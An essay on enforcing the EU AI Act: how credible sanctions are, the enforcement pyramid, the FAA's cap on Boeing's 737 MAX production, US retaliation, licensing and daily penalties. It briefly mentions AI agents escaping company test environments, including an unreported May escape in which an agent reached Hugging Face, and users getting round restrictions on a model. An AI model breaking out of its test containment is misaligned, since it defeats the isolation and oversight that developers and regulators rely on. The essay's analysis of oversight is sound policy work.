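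In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's national governments. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they called for the Commission to follow its requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market. They also asked the EU to develop the capacity to check providers' claims about their computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations.

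The letter's argument for following up is sound, because a request for information doesn't make anyone's tests safer. But the steps it lists don't fit this case very well. An evaluation under Article 92 examines a model, while the main problem may have been the company's test environment. Removing a released model from the market would be hard to justify if that model had done nothing wrong. Better next steps would be proceedings about the companies' risk assessments, or binding commitments on how they isolate their tests.

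The call for independent checks is more convincing. The Commission learned of the July break-ins because the companies told it. OpenAI did not report the May escape, so the Commission lost a chance to ask, before an agent reached Hugging Face, how OpenAI isolated its tests.

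## Judging whether a threatened sanction is credible

In September 2026, the European Commission reminded AI providers that it could recall their models in extreme cases. A provider that doesn't believe the Commission would do this has little reason to change its plans, however damaging a recall would be. The law can make a sanction severe, but whether a company takes it seriously also depends on what the authority would risk by imposing it. This is true even for licensed companies, and the American manufacturer Boeing is the best example.

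### Five questions about a threat

A company that receives a threat from an authority can judge it by asking:

- Is the legal power secure, or could a court strike the sanction down?
- Can the authority detect the breach and prove it?
- How soon would the sanction take effect?
- What would it cost the authority, and people who had nothing to do with the breach?
- Can the authority fit the sanction to the breach, and lift it afterwards?

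Becker's formula for deterrence contains a single probability that the company will have to pay. Most of these questions help estimate that probability, while the one about speed concerns how much a late sanction still matters. The question about the side effects of enforcement is the easiest to overlook because the answer isn't in any statute. An authority with a clear power and good evidence may still hold back because acting would ground holidaymakers or start a trade dispute.

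A poor answer to one question can outweigh good answers to the rest. Switzerland's aviation office had secure powers over JU-Air and years of evidence, and its measures could have taken effect within days, but it didn't act firmly until after the crash. Companies probably learn more from how an authority handled its last case than from its legal powers.

The test doesn't measure how much a sanction harms a company. A request for documents scores well on all five questions, but few companies worry much about receiving one.

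### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known argument for having sanctions of differing severity. It arranges an authority's measures in a pyramid, with the mildest at the wide base because most cases should end there. In the main example, the authority begins with persuasion and then sends a warning letter. If the company still doesn't comply, the authority moves on to civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspended licence, and finally permanent revocation.

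Their case for starting gently rests on what motivates companies. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in industries such as coal mining and nursing homes. He found that some companies obeyed the law only when it paid, but most usually obeyed it because it was the law. The same manager could behave either way on different days. Companies of the first kind will exploit an authority that only persuades, but one that mostly punishes loses the goodwill of the others and spends time in court that it needs for inspections.

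Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend "tit for tat", a strategy from game theory that the political scientist John Scholz had applied to regulation. The authority cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and goes back to cooperating once the company complies. This works because the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. A company that cheats today may save money, but it loses the authority's cooperation until it complies again.

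An authority's most severe sanction matters even if the authority hardly ever uses it. A company that refuses a polite request knows that harsher measures will follow, so it is better off agreeing early. If the authority can do nothing beyond asking, the company can refuse without consequence. The threat of punishment also helps inspectors get information. Staff tell a friendly inspector things they would hide from a hostile one, partly because they fear being punished themselves, and they would not fear an authority that never punishes.

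A severe sanction isn't credible if it is too drastic to use for ordinary offences. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. The regulator can't do this for ordinary offences, and the stations know it. They also imagine an authority that has only two sanctions for five increasingly serious offences. The sanctions suit the third and fourth offences, so the authority can't punish the two mildest without seeming unreasonable, and it punishes the worst too lightly.

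Adding intermediate sanctions makes the threat of the most severe one more credible. An authority that has already tried a warning, a fine and a partial restriction will find a shutdown much easier to defend to the public and in court.

The steps also have to come quickly enough. Ayres and Braithwaite cite research by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a company can gain by holding out and negotiating, even when complying would be worthwhile. Holding out at least postpones the cost of complying, and it may win concessions. It stops being attractive only if the penalties grow in the meantime.

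Starting with persuasion fails with two kinds of company. One is a profit-seeking company that will deal with the authority only once, because it has no future cooperation to lose. The other is a company that doesn't respond to incentives at all, which has to be stopped rather than fined.

### Objections and evidence

*Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the pyramid as arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement, but the evidence for it is thinner than its influence suggests. Some of the original support came from a study of 96 Australian agencies. One group had enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks, and hardly ever used them. This fits the theory, but it would also fit agencies that were too timid or too close to their industries to use them. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite acknowledges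 that the data can't measure how effective the agencies were.

Later research is somewhat encouraging. *Responsive regulation*, a page on John Braithwaite's website, lists several supporting studies, including a 2016 review of research on corporate crime. In that review, Schell-Busey and colleagues concluded that combining several kinds of measures deterred companies most reliably. This supports having a range of sanctions, but not necessarily using them in order from mild to severe. Braithwaite also chose the listed studies himself.

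Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who enforced new energy efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew how willing companies were to comply and what the companies planned to do. This reduced uncertainty for both sides. The AI Act is also new, but the Commission has begun with informal dialogues instead. Providers would have learned more about the Commission's intentions from an early strict decision on something simple, such as a missing training summary, than from another round of talks.

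For AI, the most relevant objection is Baldwin and Black's argument in *Really responsive regulation* (2008) that gradual escalation may be the wrong approach where a breach could lead to a catastrophe, since the authority can't risk waiting to see whether a warning letter works. Aviation law deals with this by letting an authority skip the lower steps, and requires it to do so after a level 1 finding. The Commission could also go straight to a severe measure, though nothing obliges it to.

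A more recent article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, tests the idea on resistance to governments. According to the article, peaceful resistance has been twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and a violent wing makes a peaceful movement less effective. A threat at the top of the pyramid can therefore do harm as well as good. This is a reason not to treat the pyramid as a universal law, but we can learn little from it about fines, because armed struggle is so different from market regulation.

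### Boeing's production cap

Boeing needs a production certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to build airliners. On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX shortly after take-off. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. On 24 January, it told Boeing it would not allow any increase in 737 MAX production (FAA, 2024). This capped output at 38 aircraft a month.

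A six-week audit found problems in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing process, handled and stored parts, and checked its products. The FAA gave the company 90 days to write a corrective action plan (FAA, *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, 2024).

The FAA's drastic alternative was to suspend Boeing's production certificate. In March, Leeham News (2024), an aviation news site, cited unnamed sources as saying that the FAA was considering this "nuclear option". The FAA neither confirmed nor denied the report. The certificate covered all of Boeing's airliners, including models with few quality problems, as well as spare parts and two military aircraft based on airliners. A full suspension would have hurt American exports and suppliers across the country in an election year. Leeham News pointed out that the FAA could limit a suspension to the 737 or restrict individual versions of an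 aircraft.

The FAA kept its production cap on Boeing and left the company's certificate in force. Boeing was already building fewer aircraft than the cap allowed. At *Senate Hearing 118-730* in June 2024, a senator put production at about 32 a month. Airlines therefore lost few or no deliveries to the cap that year, and Boeing lost little immediate revenue. The FAA threatened the company's growth instead. FAA administrator Mike Whitaker said in September that Boeing had to fix its safety problems to grow, and had to grow to become profitable, according to Axios (2024).

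Boeing also knew roughly what it had to do. Whitaker told the senators that the FAA would track five or six measures of production quality, each with green, yellow and red zones, and that Boeing had to stay in the green while it increased output. Inspectors would check whether the company was carrying out its plan.

The FAA raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 it approved 47. Boeing had tested its system at that rate before the final review, according to AviationPros. By July, the company was already studying further increases (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). Its own factories then became the obstacle. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the delay in reaching a steady 47 to slow wing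 production. The FAA has kept some control over production. In November, it still had to audit a new assembly line before Boeing could deliver aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

The FAA also moved in small steps when it restored Boeing's power to issue final airworthiness certificates. It had withdrawn that power for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternate weeks. Over eight months, inspectors found comparable quality whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates, so the FAA returned the task to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

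It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the cap, because the FAA also sent more inspectors and Boeing changed its chief executive. The production certificate hadn't been enough, since Boeing held one throughout the years its quality declined. Whitaker admitted that the FAA had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on paperwork audits.

The certificate did make the cap possible, however. Because Boeing needed the FAA's approval to expand, the FAA could refuse the next increase without disrupting the existing business. An AI provider doesn't ask the Commission before it adds customers or features, so the Commission has no approval to withhold.

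### The AI Act's sanctions under the same test

The table applies the five questions to the Commission's main options. Requests for information and commitments aren't punishments, but providers usually meet them first.

| Measure | Is the power secure? | What must the Commission prove? | How fast? | Cost to others | Can it be adjusted and lifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Request for information** | Yes | No breach | Weeks | Very low | Yes |
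| **Binding commitments** | Yes, but a fine for breaking them is uncertain | No breach, but the provider must offer them | As fast as the provider agrees | Low | Yes, and the Commission can reopen the case |
| **Fine** | Yes | A breach, and intention or negligence | Probably about two years, plus any appeal | Low for customers, but it may provoke the US | The amount can vary; a court can change it |
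| **Restriction of one model** | Probably | That the restriction is necessary and appropriate | Weeks or months, if the provider cooperates | Low to moderate | Yes, very easily |
| **Full withdrawal** | Probably | The same, with much stronger reasons | Weeks or months, if the provider cooperates | High | Yes for hosted models, hardly for published weights |
| **Interim measures** | Disputed | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | Days | Low before a launch, possibly high after it | Yes, if the order sets clear terms |

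Requests for information are the most credible measure, partly because refusing one is easy to prove. But a provider that answers promptly and truthfully faces no further consequences from the request itself.

Fines have the firmest legal basis of the tougher sanctions, but they take the longest. Withdrawal is faster in theory but does the most damage to customers, so providers can reasonably expect the Commission to save it for an emergency. This leaves the gap that Ayres and Braithwaite describe in the middle of the range of sanctions, since the Commission probably can't impose daily penalties.

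Restricting one model, or one of its functions, could fill part of the gap. The Commission hasn't used this power yet, so providers have no past case to judge it by, and the first restriction will probably affect expectations across the industry. Until then, the Commission has to rely partly on providers' uncertainty. Ayres and Braithwaite think this can work for a while, because even a large company with good lawyers struggles to predict which sanctions an authority would actually use. The Commission's remark about recalls was useful for this reason, but it will become less useful if the Commission repeats it without acting.

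### Too few people to check the models

The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. The FAA planned to have 55 inspectors at Boeing and its fuselage supplier Spirit AeroSystems, up from 24 just after the door panel accident and a little over 30 by June 2024. The FAA thus planned to have about 50% more people for one manufacturer and its supplier than the Commission had for evaluating models from the whole industry.

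The comparison slightly understates the AI Office's capacity, because its lawyers and compliance staff work in other units, it can appoint outside experts, and one good test of a model can replace many factory visits. Still, the Commission sent its August requests to more than 30 companies, so the office has about one evaluator per company. If five or six evaluators spent several months on one difficult model, the rest would have to cover all the other companies.

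A small staff mainly limits the AI Office's ability to detect and prove violations. Hiring more people would help provide the independent checks that November's open letter to EU leaders called for, and would probably add more credibility to threatened sanctions than another legal power would. Providers have good reason to report their test results honestly if they know the Office can repeat the tests.

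The FAA's experience suggests that a regulator's staff also have to observe the work directly. Before 2024, FAA staff spent too much time on Boeing's paperwork and too little watching the work. The AI Office would make a similar mistake if it read providers' safety reports carefully but never tested a model.

### What European businesses would lose

When the Commission restricts a model, companies that have built products on it suffer too. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about one in five EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025. That figure covers all kinds of AI and doesn't show how many businesses depend on one provider, which is what matters here.

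The dependence is also likely to grow, which makes threats of withdrawal less credible each year. The Commission could find out how large the problem is before it needs to act, for instance by asking providers how many EU businesses use each model and for what. It could then exempt critical users or give them more time. Otherwise, it will hear about the harm withdrawal would cause from the provider, which has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

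Important business customers can also help by keeping a second model ready. They are then safer from breakdowns and price rises, and the Commission can act with less hesitation.

### Retaliation by the United States

Many of the leading providers are American, so a sanction may provoke political retaliation. In September 2025, the Commission postponed a competition fine on Google after the EU's trade commissioner reportedly objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. After the Commission fined X that December, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming several, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The US government also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

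Retaliation can hurt people who have no connection with AI. If the United States raised car tariffs over a dispute about a chatbot, German carmakers would suffer and would complain to their government long before the provider's case reached court. American providers know this and may take the Commission's threats less seriously. A Chinese provider can't count on the same kind of help from Washington, so the Commission would find it hard to treat providers equally.

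The Commission still fined both Google and X, so the pressure has delayed or perhaps softened its decisions but hasn't stopped them. The X case also suggests that a small fine doesn't prevent a political backlash. X's fine was the smallest of the three under the Digital Services Act, and it still provoked threats against whole companies. If the Commission expects a backlash whatever the size of the fine, it has less reason to choose one that the provider will barely notice.

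American politics may become a little easier for the EU. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes to agree global AI rules with a president weakened by the midterm elections, after failing to win him over. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees an opportunity for talks there. But the president can still threaten tariffs or refuse visas without a vote in Congress. The US government would probably still argue that authorities should never withdraw a model, but its case is weaker because it took Anthropic's models away from foreign users in June 2026.

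### Leaving the EU or launching late

A provider can make threats too, by telling the Commission that strict enforcement will leave Europeans without the best models. There are precedents under other EU laws for delaying or withholding AI products. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its first release, following questions from the Irish data protection authority. In 2024, Apple held back its AI features for iPhones over the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta refused to offer its new multimodal models, which could process both images and text, to companies based in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

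The five questions also apply to these threats. A provider can stay out of the EU overnight without anyone's permission. But it loses sales, and its customers may sign long contracts with a competitor that stays, so a threat to leave is much more believable from a company that earns 3% of its revenue in the EU than from one that earns 25%. Apple's delayed features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, and Bard's delay also ended, so a late launch is a more realistic threat than a permanent exit.

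The Commission shouldn't always fear a delayed EU launch. If a provider launches elsewhere first, the AI Office gets a few months to see how the model behaves before Europeans depend on it, which is some of what a licence would provide. A delay helps less with risks that cross borders. A criminal in another country can use a model to attack a European hospital whether or not the provider sells it in the EU, and a provider that never enters the EU market escapes most of the Act's duties.

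Italy also set a precedent for making a provider leave and letting it return. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. The authority used an established legal power, the order took effect quickly, and OpenAI could meet the conditions itself. But ChatGPT was only four months old and few Italian businesses depended on it, so an authority would find the same order much harder to issue today.

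### Proposals for a licence

The most far-reaching remedy is to require a licence for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that he would create an agency to grant and revoke these licences. Microsoft supported a similar system, and that September the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included one in a proposed law. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed it and called for rules on risky uses of AI instead. Altman has since moved away from the idea, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The US executive order of June 2026 also ruled out mandatory licensing.

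A licence would help most with speed and proof, because doubts would delay the launch instead of the sanction. The authority could also attach conditions and raise limits gradually, as the FAA did with Boeing.

Critics object that a licence protects large companies, which can afford the paperwork, against new competitors. A high threshold would reduce this problem, because few start-ups can pay to train a frontier model. A stronger, practical objection is that the AI Office may have too few evaluators. Suppose that each application needed six evaluators for three months. The Office's 36 evaluators could then assess 24 models a year if they did nothing else. Providers that had to wait would blame the Office for the delay, and it would be under pressure to approve models it hadn't examined properly.

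It is also unclear what a licence applicant would have to prove, because the risks are hard to measure. Once hundreds of thousands of businesses used a licensed model, revoking its licence would be as hard as withdrawing an unlicensed model is now. A licence would be most useful before launch, when nobody depends on the model yet.

### Daily penalties for clear obligations

Adding daily penalties to the AI Act would be a much smaller change. EU legislators have already accepted them for online platforms and for holders of EASA certificates. At the platform rate, a provider with €10 billion in turnover could pay up to about €1.4 million a day. Daily penalties would provide a sanction in the middle of the enforcement pyramid, because refusing to comply would become more expensive every day without interrupting any customer's service.

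CCIA Europe would probably oppose this, having already objected to the Commission's interim powers. But one of its main complaints was that the Commission had gone beyond the Act, and an amendment by the Parliament and the Council would address that. A better objection is that the Act's duties are often vague, and it would be unfair to charge a provider by the day for an inadequate risk assessment if nobody had told it what would count as adequate.

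Daily penalties should apply only where the provider knows exactly what to do, such as handing over a document, giving access to a model or carrying out a measure that the Commission has described precisely. The main drawback is the time it would take to add them to the Act. Legislators amended it in July 2026 without doing so, and they may not want to reopen it soon.

### Published grades and fixed deadlines

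The Commission could adopt grades and deadlines by itself, as a policy on how it will use its existing powers. Aviation law is the obvious model, and the open letter's call for full enforcement also supports this approach. Published deadlines would make it harder for the Commission to back down, since everyone could see when it missed one. Ayres and Braithwaite compare automatic punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it to show its enemy that the army can't retreat.

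They also warn that regulation becomes more adversarial and less flexible as it moves in this direction. Braithwaite adds that authorities should rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and AI fits that description. A rigid timetable could lead providers to concentrate on what the deadlines cover and neglect new risks that nobody has graded yet.

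The Commission should commit to a date for its next decision without committing to a punishment. It could promise, for example, that within three months of a serious incident it would open proceedings, accept commitments or publish its reasons for doing neither. This would leave room for judgement but prevent a case from dragging on without a decision. The Commission may still be reluctant, because a provider could cite the policy in court whenever the Commission departed from it.

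### Restricting one feature or use

Article 93 probably covers narrow restrictions, in which case they need no new law. One example is Harshvardhan Pandit's suggestion of cutting off internet access until a provider has fixed its safety problems. CCIA Europe also wants the Commission to show more restraint, though it would prefer a higher threshold for acting to a choice of smaller measures. The open letter argues for keeping removal from the market available, which is compatible with a narrow restriction because the restriction can be the step before removal.

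Nobody has tried a measure like the FAA's cap with AI models, but the Commission could ask a provider to stop accepting new EU business customers for a model until the provider had completed a missing test. Existing customers would keep their service, and the provider would lose growth, which companies competing for market share value most. The Commission could loosen the restriction in stages, as with the cap.

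Such a freeze wouldn't suit every risk. If the model can already help someone build a weapon, protecting existing customers from disruption makes no sense, and the Commission should ask for the dangerous function to be disabled for everyone. Users may get around this, for example by asking for the same help in smaller pieces, so the AI Office would have to keep testing whether the restriction worked, which again takes staff. None of these measures helps once a provider has published the model's weights.
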